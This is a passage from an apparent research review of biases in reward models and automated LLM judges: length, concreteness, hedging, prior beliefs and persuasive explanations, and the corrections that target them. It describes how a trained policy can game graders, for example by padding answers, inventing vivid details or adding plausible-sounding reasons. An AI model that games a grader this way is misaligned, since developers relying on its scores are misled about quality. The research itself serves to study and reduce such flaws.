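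This result comes closest to supporting the charge about reasoning. The specific answer about exercise gives a chain of causes, while the vague one gives only conclusions. On speed limits, the same preference for vagueness would favor an answer that mentions safety, noise, air quality and community life over one that explains stopping distances. The reward model would be passing over an argument, but for a list of headings rather than a story.

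### Length, rewarded and penalized

Length matters here because stories and examples make an answer longer. The four reward models that Park and colleagues tested ranked only 12% to 47% of the length pairs correctly, and each did worse on length than on concreteness. Park and colleagues attribute this to preference data in which most of the winning answers came from GPT-4, which tends to write long answers.

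Developers have since cleaned up their training data to remove this bias, and some seem to have gone too far. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used grade-school math problems, where correctness is easy to establish. They had a small Llama model try each problem 100 times, then picked one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then padded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. A reward model that ignores length should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one just as often when the correct one is padded.

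| Reward model | Prefers the correct solution at normal length | Prefers the correct solution when padded |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

When solutions were similar in length, the DeBERTa model did not distinguish correct ones from incorrect ones. It appeared to be good at math when the correct solution was also the longer one. The four newer models, by contrast, preferred incorrect solutions once the correct ones were padded.

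Length seems to explain most of the AllenAI model's drop. When Fein and colleagues removed the part of the model's internal activity that tracked length, it preferred the padded correct solution 75.5% of the time, up from 56.2%. The same correction made little difference to the Skywork model based on Llama. The padding may also have introduced mistakes, which a reward model should mark down.

The AllenAI model doesn't penalize length in general. In JudgeBiasBench, where it appears as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, it reversed 38.2% of its correct verdicts when Zhou and colleagues lengthened the worse answer and shortened the better one. The Skywork model based on Llama also tends to give longer answers higher scores on RewardBench 2 (correlation 0.267), although longer answers may often be better on that benchmark. A reward model can evidently penalize padding in a math solution and reward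 length in a conversation, so results on math are a poor guide to how it would score a long anecdote in an answer about traffic.

Fein and colleagues also tested expressions of doubt, which matter because sound arguments often need caveats. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of correct answers to questions from four benchmarks. With this phrase added, the five reward models preferred the correct answer to an incorrect one 22.6 percentage points less often on average. On the grade-school math questions, the Skywork model based on Llama chose a correct answer with this phrase over a direct incorrect one only 26.5% of the time.

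Admitting uncertainty about an answer differs from adding a caveat that improves the reasoning, such as the one about luck in Millbrook. But if reward models treat the two alike, a sound answer will lose points for its caveats.

### What these tests imply for anecdotes

None of the experiments above added an anecdote or a mental image to an answer while holding its reasoning fixed. The closest is an edit in JudgeBiasBench that changes emotional tone, for instance by calling it "wonderful and exciting" that 0.11 is greater than 0.9. Across the seven reward models, this edit reversed between 4.7% and 14.9% of correct verdicts, and for each model it reversed a smaller share than added detail did. It is an imperfect test of vividness, because an excited sentence may give the reader nothing to picture, and the story about the boy in Millbrook is moving without any excitement.

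The automated search by Wang and colleagues could have found a preference for anecdotes, but none of its 17 candidates was one. This is only weak evidence that the Skywork model has no such preference, because the search works best for features that already appear in a fair share of the sampled answers. The researchers also discouraged it from proposing features that require major changes to an answer, as adding an anecdote usually does.

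The findings on concreteness don't carry over simply to anecdotes. A reward model that favors numbers would score the plain, sound speed-limit answer above the vivid, faulty one. But a policy could easily change that by adding the boy's age, the date of the accident and the weight of the van. These details are concrete and easy to invent, and they have no bearing on whether lower limits prevent deaths. With them, the faulty answer could score higher even if the reward model gave no credit for the story itself.

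## Whether automated judges can tell a strong argument from a weak one

Language models can tell strong arguments from weak ones better than chance, but not reliably. A judge that misses the flaw in the Millbrook answer has to score it on something else, such as the candle in the bakery window, the number of details, or whether the conclusion fits its prior beliefs. People disagree so much about the strength of arguments that their verdicts are a poor standard for measuring how often this happens. The clearest evidence comes from tests in which researchers knew beforehand that an argument had no support or that an answer was wrong.

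### Agreement with crowd workers

Ocampo and colleagues gave 12 open-weight language models pairs of arguments that crowd workers had already compared. The arguments came from 20 debate topics and were mostly a few sentences long. For each pair, a model had to pick the argument that was stronger in logic, in rhetoric or as a contribution to settling the dispute, or call it a tie. The best model was a 70-billion-parameter Llama that was also given three example comparisons for each topic. The table shows how often its answers matched the crowd's.

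| Quality judged | Llama 70B | Always answering "A" | Answering at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical (cogency) | 53.0% | 48.3% | 35.6% |
| Rhetorical (effectiveness) | 52.8% | 45.6% | 35.7% |
| Dialectical (reasonableness) | 53.0% | 46.8% | 36.1% |

On cogency, the best model matched people less than five points more often than a program that always picks the first argument. Ties explain some of this, since the crowd workers called roughly 12% of the pairs a tie. But even if all of the model's matches were on pairs with a winner, it would have picked that winner only 60% of the time. (The paper also reports Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. Its kappa for random answers is 0.29 when it should be near zero, so the percentages are safer.)

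The model did better at ranking whole collections of arguments than at judging single pairs, because errors on single pairs partly cancel out. Its ranking by cogency correlated at 0.47 with the crowd's. Averaged over the three qualities, its rankings correlated at 0.83 with those of a Qwen model of similar size, so the two models' rankings were much closer to each other than to people's. The models may share a standard that people don't use, or the crowd's labels may contain many random errors. Only one worker judged each pair, so the data can't show how often two workers would have agreed.

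The nearly identical results for the three qualities don't show that the model can judge each one separately, because a model that went by its general impression would produce much the same results. Cogent arguments are usually also effective in debates of this kind, and the prompts included no instruction to ignore the other qualities. Ocampo and colleagues themselves warn that a model might mistake confident phrasing for logic.

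Results were worse for some older models on *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 46 tasks collected from earlier research on argumentation. Nine of the tasks concern quality, such as picking the better of two arguments or rating one as low, medium or high. Two DeepSeek-R1 models scored between 0.37 and 0.40 on these nine, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives every possible label equal weight. Random guessing would score about 0.41 if all labels were equally common, and somewhat less otherwise. On a group of tasks that includes naming fallacies, the same models scored between 0.23 and 0.29.

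### Fifteen divided appeals

A few sentences from a debate website may not contain much reasoning to judge. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used harder material. Its 15 cases were appeals in which at least one human judge had dissented, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four language models acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides. 20 automated judges, some of them the same model with more or less reasoning, read the facts and one argument from each side and decided the case. The advocates changed sides at random, so an advocate could win more than half the time only if its arguments influenced the judge.

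All 20 judges were open to influence. Averaged over all pairings of advocates, the more persuasive one won between 58% and 70% of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and 91% of the time.

A judge that is hard to influence may have a firm view of the law, or it may be unable to tell the two arguments apart. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning seemed the hardest to influence, but its verdict changed in 58% of trials when Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the parties, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Suttle and Lillis also had each judge decide each case without any arguments, then showed it an argument for only the side it had ruled against. GPT-5 nano switched sides in 82% of those trials. Gemini 3.1 Pro switched in 7% or 11%, depending on how long it could think, and swapping the order of the parties changed its verdict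 in only 11% of trials. The stronger model therefore seems to form its own view, while the weaker one mostly can't compare two arguments.

To test whether the judges responded to legal content, Suttle and Lillis had two versions of the same advocate argue against each other. One version received only the facts, and the other also received a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. The table shows how often the better-informed version won.

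| Judge | GPT-4o as advocate | GPT-5.1 as advocate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56% | 52% |
| DeepSeek (chat model) | 68% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 51% |
| GPT-5.1 | 59% | 54% |

The real arguments came out ahead in all eight trials. If they made no difference, that would happen once in 256 attempts (p = 0.0039). The evidence is probably weaker than this suggests, because the trials share the same 15 cases and so aren't independent. Only the 68% result is statistically significant by itself. Still, the judges gave some credit for better legal points, and the effect was larger for GPT-4o, which could benefit more from being given those points.

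Knowing the right points explains only a small part of an advocate's persuasiveness. When all the advocates had seen the real arguments, the strongest still beat the weakest in 66% to 91% of trials. Most of its advantage must have come from how it selected, developed and expressed its points. Suttle and Lillis call this form, but they include logical structure in it as well as style. A judge should prefer a fully developed reason to a bare mention of it. The experiment therefore shows that the judges respond to more than the list of points, but not that they respond to decoration.

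The judges also differed in whether they favored more arguments. Four Qwen judges and one version of GPT-5 nano significantly favored the side that made more separate arguments, while both versions of Gemini 3 Pro and one version of GPT-5.1 favored the side that made fewer. The argument counts are uncertain because a language model produced them, and when two research assistants counted the arguments in 50 texts, they agreed on the number for only one text.

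### When the experts disagree

Suttle and Lillis also asked two law graduates to compare 180 pairs of the advocates' arguments. Both arguments in a pair supported the same side of the same case, and the graduates chose the one they thought more likely to persuade a judge. The table shows how often each graduate chose each advocate.

| Advocate | First graduate | Second graduate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 66% | 59% |
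| GPT-4o | 44% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33% | 48% |

Both graduates ranked GPT-5.1 first, as the automated judges did. The judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but the first graduate put Gemini last and the second put Claude last. Suttle and Lillis infer that the judges respond to features the graduates didn't think were important. That may be right, but each percentage is based on 90 comparisons and has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the second graduate's whole ranking could be due to chance.

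The graduates agreed on only 100 of the 180 pairs (56%). This gives a kappa of 0.116, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If one argument in each pair is better, and the graduates work independently and are equally likely to pick it, each would have to be right about 67% of the time to produce 56% agreement, since 0.67² + 0.33² is about 0.56. A flawless judge would agree with either graduate on only 67% of the pairs, and a judge that was right 80% of the time would agree on 60%. Low agreement with people is therefore weak evidence that an automated judge is bad at assessing arguments.

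It is also a reason to doubt that preference data clearly record which arguments are better. When judgments of the reasoning are this noisy, even a mild shared preference for vivid writing can account for much of the agreement among the labels.

### Agreeing with the conclusion

Researchers can avoid the problem of a weak human standard by using plainly empty arguments. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models rate the persuasiveness of short texts from 1 to 7. People gave a 1 to both "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" and "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19". The model gave the first a 1 but the second a 6, and its explanation included praise for the second text's "reliance on evidence and scientific consensus", although the text contained no evidence.

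All 15 models in the study scored arguments partly on the position taken. On average, denying a harmful or false claim scored up to 3.4 points higher than asserting it. A bare statement that matched what a model had learned in training could also score higher than a well-written argument for the opposite view. Telling the models to judge only the rhetoric, regardless of the position, didn't solve the problem.

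Giving credit for truth is sometimes justified, because a cogent argument needs acceptable premises, but a bare assertion has none. Zahraei and colleagues also found the same bias where there was no truth to recognize. They trained a small model on 1,002 documents praising an invented person, Dr. Soriel Anvik. The model's rating of "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, and its rating of some strong arguments against him fell from 7 to 1. These are the extreme cases, and the average shift was a little over one point. Training another copy on documents that criticized him moved the ratings in the opposite direction.

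Preference training made the bias worse in Tulu 3, the one model family that Zahraei and colleagues followed through its development. The second of its three stages was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference data without a separate reward model. The table shows how much higher the denial of a claim scored than the claim, for the first of four prompts.

| After this stage | Harmful claims | Misinformation |
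|---|---|---|
| Imitation of good answers | 1.97 | 2.44 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 2.44 | 3.29 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 2.38 | 3.14 |

Zahraei and colleagues attribute the bias to the training data rather than the training method, because it is present after every stage. But the DPO stage introduced new data and a new method together, so comparing the stages can't separate their effects.

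Zahraei and colleagues examined a model's reasoning when it gave bare assertions a score of 5 or more. In 88% of these cases, the model identified the lack of evidence but gave a high score anyway, often because the claim was generally accepted. Better detection of flaws wouldn't correct these scores. Judges can also set aside evidence they gathered themselves. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge checked that all 200 rows of a database had been copied correctly, then failed the work because a supposed expert had said it was faulty.

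Giving a judge the correct answer doesn't necessarily help either. Lee, Hwang and colleagues found in *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) that scores became unreliable when the reference answer conflicted with what the judge had learned in training.

This bias has little to do with illustration. The four answers about speed limits all reach the same conclusion, so a judge that favors that conclusion might raise all four scores by about the same amount and leave their order unchanged. But when answers reach different conclusions, a policy could earn more reward by adopting the conclusion the judge favors than by improving its reasons. A developer might also read high scores for familiar opinions as a sign that the judge recognizes good arguments.

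### A plausible explanation is enough

Other researchers have found that text written to sway a grader can raise the marks it gives. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* that ordinary explanations can do the same. They tested 14 models that can read images as well as text. Each judge saw an image, a question about it (such as which country on a chart has the second-lowest income) and a proposed answer, and had to decide whether the answer was correct. Of the 180 answers in the main test, 96 were wrong.

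The judges saw the answer either alone or with a supporting text of 80 to 100 words. Some texts were plain explanations, some were step-by-step reasoning, and others used one of 41 persuasion techniques. The table gives the average share of answers that the judges accepted.

| Text with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 76.7% |
| Plain explanation | 70.3% | 87.4% |
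| Step-by-step reasoning | 71.4% | 88.3% |
| Deliberate persuasion | 70.1% | 87.4% |

The judges' rejection rate for wrong answers fell by 12.7 points with a plain explanation and by 12.5 points with deliberate persuasion. The judges became more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong, but their ability to tell the two apart didn't clearly change. Their overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so a developer who checked only accuracy would hardly have noticed the change.

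Stories were not especially persuasive to these judges. When the model writing the texts could see the image, storytelling lowered the judges' rejection rate for wrong answers by 11.6 points and testimonials from non-experts lowered it by 10.9, both less than the average technique (12.7). Appeals to evidence lowered it by 14.9. Across the 41 techniques, the amount of persuasive rhetoric in the texts did not correlate with their effect.

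What the texts said affected how strict the judges were. Generic filler about "key visual elements" made them slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from a different question made them much stricter. They seem to have checked whether the explanation supported the answer (the relevance of its premises, in argumentation theory), but not carefully enough whether it was true of the image (the premises' acceptability).

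Two of the commercial judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when these came with an explanation. Luna also became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, although explanations misled it on a second set of images. The other judges' errors weren't due only to hard questions. On an easier set, the judges answered 93% of the questions correctly on their own, but persuasive texts still lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%.

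These results suggest that the faulty answer about Millbrook could mislead a judge even without the candle. The plain version still gives a specific, relevant reason in good order, and that may be enough. If so, vividness is a smaller part of the problem, but the problem is larger than a bias toward illustration because plain answers with faulty arguments can mislead judges too.

### Judges that reason first

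Many language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and this improves their judgment on ordinary tests. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared three small Qwen models with and without this step on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which the better answer is already known. With the step, the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters, improved from 77% to 96% accuracy on reasoning problems and from 60% to 79% on deliberately difficult chat questions. It gained only one point on easy chat questions, where it was 95% accurate without the step.

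Reasoning also made that model harder to mislead with length. When Jayarao and colleagues padded the worse answer, the model's verdicts were consistent 83% of the time with reasoning and 74% without it. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored below 50% on difficult chat questions and on safety even with reasoning, so reasoning didn't make up for its lack of ability.

Most of this gain came on questions where a judge can work out the solution and compare it with the two answers. A judge can't do that when deciding whether a few cities are enough to support a general claim about speed limits, and the evidence on arguments is less encouraging. Ocampo and colleagues found no consistent benefit from asking models to consider premises, relevance and sufficiency in turn. But they required the models to reply with a single label, so the models couldn't write out their reasoning, and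 the result is weak evidence about judges that do.

Zahraei and colleagues asked the judges for written reasoning, which increased the bias toward familiar beliefs in 40% of conditions. In one debate task, both sides gave speeches with the same structure. An OLMo model favored the side with the true claim by 0.36 points without explaining its ratings and by 2.86 points when it explained them. Its explanations cited factual accuracy instead of the quality of the speeches. Asking for reasons may simply have prompted the model to recall its existing beliefs.

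The legal experiment compared ten pairs of judges, with the two in each pair differing mainly in how much they reasoned. In seven pairs, the judge that reasoned more changed its verdict more often when the parties swapped places. Most of the differences were small, and every judge was told to think step by step, so even those with little built-in reasoning wrote some out. In contrast, GPT-5 nano changed its verdict much less often with more reasoning, in 31% of trials instead of 58%.

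For images, Cai and colleagues found that explanations still raised the ratings of wrong answers when the judges reasoned first. Telling judges to work out their own answer before looking at the proposed one helped more, increasing the rejection of wrong answers by a relative 13%. The commercial judges in the main experiments ran at their lowest reasoning settings, so these results may underestimate what the same models can do.

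### From prompted judges to reward models

The judges in these studies were all language models that gave verdicts or ratings in words, not scoring reward models. Some of the findings can't apply to a scoring model. It reads each answer separately, so the order of two answers doesn't matter, and it gets no instructions on how to judge.

Other weaknesses probably do carry over. A scoring model usually starts from the same kind of language model as a judge, with the same beliefs, and it gives its score without writing out any reasoning. It is therefore most like the Qwen judges that answered immediately and did worse on difficult pairs.

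The tendency to accept explained answers would affect a scoring model differently, because training compares the scores of answers to the same prompt. If every answer comes with an equally plausible explanation, each gets roughly the same bonus, and the bonuses cancel out. The bonus changes the outcome when only one answer has an explanation or when one explanation sounds better than another. The policy then earns reward for making its reasons sound relevant, whether or not they are true.

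Training could also make a scoring model better at judging arguments than the model it started from. None of the judges in the argument-quality and legal studies were specially trained for those tasks, so their results don't show the best a trained model could do. But a reward model can learn to recognize cogency only if its training labels depend on it.

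## Correcting reward models for surface features

Developers can make a reward model much less sensitive to length, jargon or added detail by changing its training data or editing the finished model. But most corrections also make the model less accurate when the better answer has the feature, and some make it penalize the feature. Training a policy on a corrected model can also strengthen a different bias.

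### New pairs in which the feature loses

If raters tend to pick answers with a certain feature, a developer can add training pairs in which the answer with that feature loses. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this with the public data behind their four reward models. They looked for pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o rewrite only the losing answer to add it. They then trained the reward models further on these pairs, mixed with ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena.

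The reward models' average disagreement with the human majority across five features fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. Accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, two features that the models hadn't favored more than people did. In every new training pair, the rejected response has the feature, so training lowers the feature's score whether or not that score was too high.

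Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o write new losing answers from scratch. Each had to look plausible, contain a subtle error and emphasize one feature, such as concrete detail. GPT-4o then checked whether the original winner was still better, and this check removed 11.9% of the new answers. During training, the reward model had to score the winner above the original loser and several of the new ones at once. The table compares this method with ordinary training on the same preference data. The edits come from JudgeBiasBench and either add a feature to the worse answer or remove it from the better one.

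| Base model and training | Correct verdicts reversed by the edits | Accuracy before the edits | Accuracy after the edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, ordinary | 33.3% | 77.0% | 56.9% |
| Qwen 7B, with the new answers | 12.2% | 75.5% | 80.5% |
| Llama 8B, ordinary | 31.2% | 79.8% | 60.0% |
| Llama 8B, with the new answers | 9.3% | 77.2% | 83.7% |

Most of the improvement came from the new answers rather than from comparing several at once. When Zhou and colleagues added the answers but kept the ordinary training objective, the Qwen model reversed 14.4% of its correct verdicts. Accuracy on other benchmarks changed little, rising slightly on RewardBench and falling by 2.6 and 4.0 points on JudgeBench, another collection of answer pairs.

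The last column suggests that the correction went too far. Both corrected models were more accurate after the edits, while a reward model that ignored the features would be about equally accurate before and after. The corrected models seem to have learned that an answer with one of these features is probably the worse one. The edits may also have made the worse answers slightly worse, but every existing reward model in the study was less accurate after them.

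Both methods require a developer to name the surface features in advance. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from the qualities that should matter, such as factuality and relevance. A language model lists these qualities for each question, then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of them. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. To teach it to ignore everything else, the researchers also pair two answers with an unrelated question and label them a tie. Neither answer helps with the new question, so the reward model should score them equally, and any gap must come from something other than quality.

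This method raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%, with gains of up to 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning. In principle, it could reduce a reward model's preference for vivid writing even if nobody had thought to look for that preference. However, the tie labels don't guarantee this, because a reward model could learn to ignore a vivid detail, such as a candle in a bakery window, when the question is about baking bread and still give credit for it when the question is about speed limits.

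### Editing a finished reward model

Before a reward model gives a score, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers, or vector. Fein and colleagues averaged the vectors of padded answers and of concise ones, and took the difference as the direction that stands for length. If h is an answer's vector and p is this direction, scaled to length 1, the corrected vector is

h − (p · h)p

The model then computes its score from the corrected vector, which no longer varies along p. The method requires no retraining, only a set of contrasting answers. It reduced biases related to length, expressions of doubt and the position of an answer in a list. Correcting for all three lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 across five reward models from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the models picked the best of 64 solutions to math problems, the length correction raised the share of correct picks from 62.1%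 to 62.8%.

The method failed to correct sycophancy because Fein and colleagues couldn't make the reward models agree less with users who were wrong without also making them agree less with users who were right, or causing other harm. Removing a direction can also destroy useful information. They tested whether the reward models preferred high confidence on correct answers and low confidence on incorrect ones. Removing the directions for confidence raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one Skywork model, but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. Vividness may be more like agreement than like length, because the same kind of image can explain a good reason or hide the lack of one.

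Shinoda and colleagues corrected reward models by editing individual neurons. Using 500 answer pairs, they found the neurons whose activity correlated most with five features: length, paragraph breaks, words repeated from the question, exclamation marks and bold type. They held these neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, at their median values when the reward model scored an answer. They then used two small reward models to choose training data for a Llama model. The correction raised the Llama model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 37.5% to 41.9% with one reward model and from 37.8% to 39.5% with the other.

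These edits are the same for every set of questions, whereas *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) chooses edits to suit each set. It changes only the reward model's last step, which multiplies the answer's vector by a set of weights to get the score. For each of several features, including length, formatting, confidence and flattery, the method finds the direction that varies with the feature and reduces the weights along it. It uses the strength that changes scores most without lowering accuracy on ordinary preference pairs by more than a fixed amount. Given a new collection of answers, it ranks the features by how strongly the scores vary with them and by how much each edit would change the scores, then combines the top few edits. This step needs no preference labels for these answers, and 100 examples were enough to reproduce the choice made from the full collection in 89% of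 trials.

Liu and colleagues built one of their tests, Arena-StyleConflict, from Chatbot Arena votes in which style and the visitors' preference conflict. Over five reward models, average accuracy on it rose from 32.8% to 50.8%. That is a large gain, but random guessing would score 50%, and three of the five models were still wrong more often than right. The method gained 8.3 points on pairs from another benchmark in which the worse answer is longer or more richly formatted, and 6.9 on JudgeBiasBench. All three tests set surface features against quality, so a reward model that penalized those features too heavily would also do well on them. The limit on lost accuracy reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

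The policies that Liu and colleagues trained provide better evidence. Training with the original reward model lengthened a small Qwen model's answers from 274 words to 331, while training with the edited one lengthened them to 285. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of the shorter answers 4.5 out of 10, compared with 4.3 for the longer ones. A Llama model's answers were also shorter with the edited reward model (291 words instead of 318) and equal in quality.

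### Why easy and hard pairs move in opposite directions

RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, shows the downside of correcting for surface features. It contains each answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and bold type. The better answer has the richer style in easy pairs, the worse answer has it in hard pairs, and both answers have the same style in normal pairs.

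Suppose a reward model gives the better answer a lead of q points for its content and gives the richer style a bonus of s points. The better answer's total lead is then

- q + s in an easy pair
- q in a normal pair
- q − s in a hard pair

Lowering s makes the reward model less accurate on easy pairs and more accurate on hard ones, even if its ability to judge content stays the same. At s = 0, all three accuracies are equal. If s is negative, the model is more accurate on hard pairs than on easy ones.

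The last column of the table estimates s from the published accuracies. If q follows a bell curve across pairs, and z converts a percentage into standard deviations on that curve, then s is half of z(easy accuracy) − z(hard accuracy). Length regression, an existing method that Shinoda and colleagues used for comparison, estimates how a reward model's scores rise with length and subtracts that trend.

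| Reward model and correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Style bonus (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 9B, none | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 0.67 |
| Gemma 9B, reweighted data | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 0.23 |
| GRM 2B, none | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% | 0.61 |
| GRM 2B, neurons held at medians | 86.2% | 71.9% | 47.6% | 0.57 |
| GRM 2B, length regression | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% | 0.04 |
| FsfairX, none | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 0.60 |
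| FsfairX, neurons held at medians | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 0.62 |
| FsfairX, length regression | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | −0.30 |

Length regression nearly eliminated GRM's bonus for a rich style. In FsfairX, it turned the bonus into a penalty half as large. Holding neurons at their medians avoided the accuracy loss on easy pairs mainly because it hardly changed the bonus. Accuracy on normal pairs, where only content distinguishes the answers, moved by less than two points in every case, so the corrections barely affected how well the reward models recognized the better answer.

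The reweighted data come from Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*. They estimated how giving more weight to each of 74,508 training pairs would change the reward model's errors on the easy, normal and hard pairs in RM-Bench. They then chose weights that should increase errors on easy pairs and reduce them on hard ones, and trained the model again. For the roughly 5% of pairs with negative weights, they swapped the winner and the loser. Over five training runs, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on hard pairs and fell by 14.0 on easy ones. They used RM-Bench both to choose the weights and to measure the result, so the gain on new material could be smaller. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 1.4 points. Weighting the pairs by length alone overcorrected, leaving accuracy higher on hard pairs than on easy ones, and reduced accuracy on RewardBench 2 much more.

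Some of the original verdicts on easy pairs were right only because of the style bonus, so losing accuracy on those pairs isn't always a loss of judgment. The loss matters when the feature is real evidence of quality. Wang and colleagues cite figures in which the longer answer wins 56% to 63% of the time in open preference data, and raters may often have good reason to choose it.

The reweighting hurt accuracy on safety questions that sound dangerous but deserve an answer, where a full reply is better than a short refusal. On easy pairs of this kind, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced most of the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a reply had beaten a refusal no more than half as long. Their method had reduced the average weight of these pairs to 0.27. When they set it back to 1, the drop shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the gain on hard pairs remained. A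 correction for illustration could do similar damage by giving less weight to training pairs in which an answer with a helpful example beat a bare assertion.

### When a correction strengthens another bias

Correcting a reward model for one surface feature can remove that bias and still make the trained policy worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes how removing one bias can shift optimization to a feature that correlates with it.

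A simple case has two features, length and confidence. Let the reward model give g₁ points for each standard deviation of length and g₂ for each standard deviation of confidence. Suppose both features follow bell curves among the starting policy's answers, with a correlation of ρ. Under the optimal policy, with penalty weight β, average confidence changes by

(g₂ + ρg₁) / β

If longer answers tend to hedge more, ρ might be −0.5. With β = 1, g₁ = 0.5 and g₂ = 0.3, confidence then rises by only 0.05 standard deviations, because rewarding length also rewards hedging. Without the reward for length (g₁ = 0), confidence rises by 0.30 standard deviations, six times as much, although the reward model gives the same credit for confidence as before.

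If ρ were +0.5 instead, the same correction would reduce the rise in confidence from 0.55 to 0.30. So the result depends on the answers the policy writes. In both cases, a test on a fixed set of answers would show that the credit for length had disappeared and the credit for confidence hadn't changed.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same reward model, correction and test data can lead to four different outcomes, depending on the starting policy: a clean success, a success with a side effect, a shift to another bias, or an overcorrection that lowers quality. No score computed from the fixed test data can distinguish these outcomes, even if it uses the true quality of every answer. Developers can distinguish them by training policies on the original and corrected reward models, then comparing the quality and other features of the policies' answers.

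They also produced the effect in a small Llama model trained with GRPO against a Skywork reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens of an answer and repeated each setting four times.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

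Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, and sycophancy didn't change significantly. Training without the penalty didn't affect confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused the changes in both. The shift toward confidence may not have caused the lost accuracy, though. Confidence rose by only 0.04, and a model penalized for length may leave out facts or reasoning it needs to reach the right answer. The penalty was also severe. In JudgeBiasBench, this reward model scored the better answer about 9 points above the worse one on average, so the penalty for 100 extra tokens was almost as large as that gap.

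Lamparth and colleagues also retested the length regression from the table above. With all prompts pooled, it reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But policy training compares answers to the same prompt, and in those comparisons the four strongest reward models now favored shorter answers. Three of them had a stronger length bias than before the correction. Among 30 published works on correcting such biases, the researchers found none that reported enough to rule out a shift to another bias. Twelve showed that the policy's answers improved, but didn't track other features that might have changed.

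A penalty on anecdotes could have the same kind of side effect. If a policy's answers contain either a story or statistics, but rarely both, removing the reward for stories will push it toward statistics. Some reward models also reward invented details, so the policy might replace a true story about one town with made-up figures about nine towns.

### Building training pairs for illustration

None of these studies tested a correction on anecdotes or mental images, but the four answers about speed limits can illustrate one. Following Bharadwaj and colleagues, a developer would start with a pair in which the plain, sound answer is preferred to the plain, faulty one, then rewrite the faulty answer to make it vivid. The new pair would contain the answer about stopping distances and the one about the boy outside the bakery, and the developer would mark the first as preferred.

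This comparison matters most, but it is a poor training set by itself. A reward model can fit the label by giving more credit for soundness or less for vividness. If it can't detect the faulty generalization, it can only do the second, and it will learn to mark down every vivid answer, including the one about the girl and the ball. Other pairs can prevent this. The table shows how each kind of pair would change a reward model that adds points for soundness and for vividness.

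| Training pair | Label | Credit for soundness | Credit for vividness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sound and vivid faulty | Plain sound wins | Rises | Falls |
| Vivid sound and plain faulty | Vivid sound wins | Rises | Rises |
| Vivid sound and vivid faulty | Vivid sound wins | Rises | No change |
| Vivid sound and plain sound | Tie | No change | Moves toward zero |

Training can use equal numbers of two kinds of pair. In one, a sound, plain answer is preferred to an unsound, vivid one, and in the other, a sound, vivid answer is preferred to an unsound, plain one. Both reward soundness, and their effects on vividness oppose each other. Adding pairs in which a vivid answer and an equally sound plain one are labeled as tied removes any remaining preference for vividness, though a developer who wants to reward helpful illustrations might leave these out.

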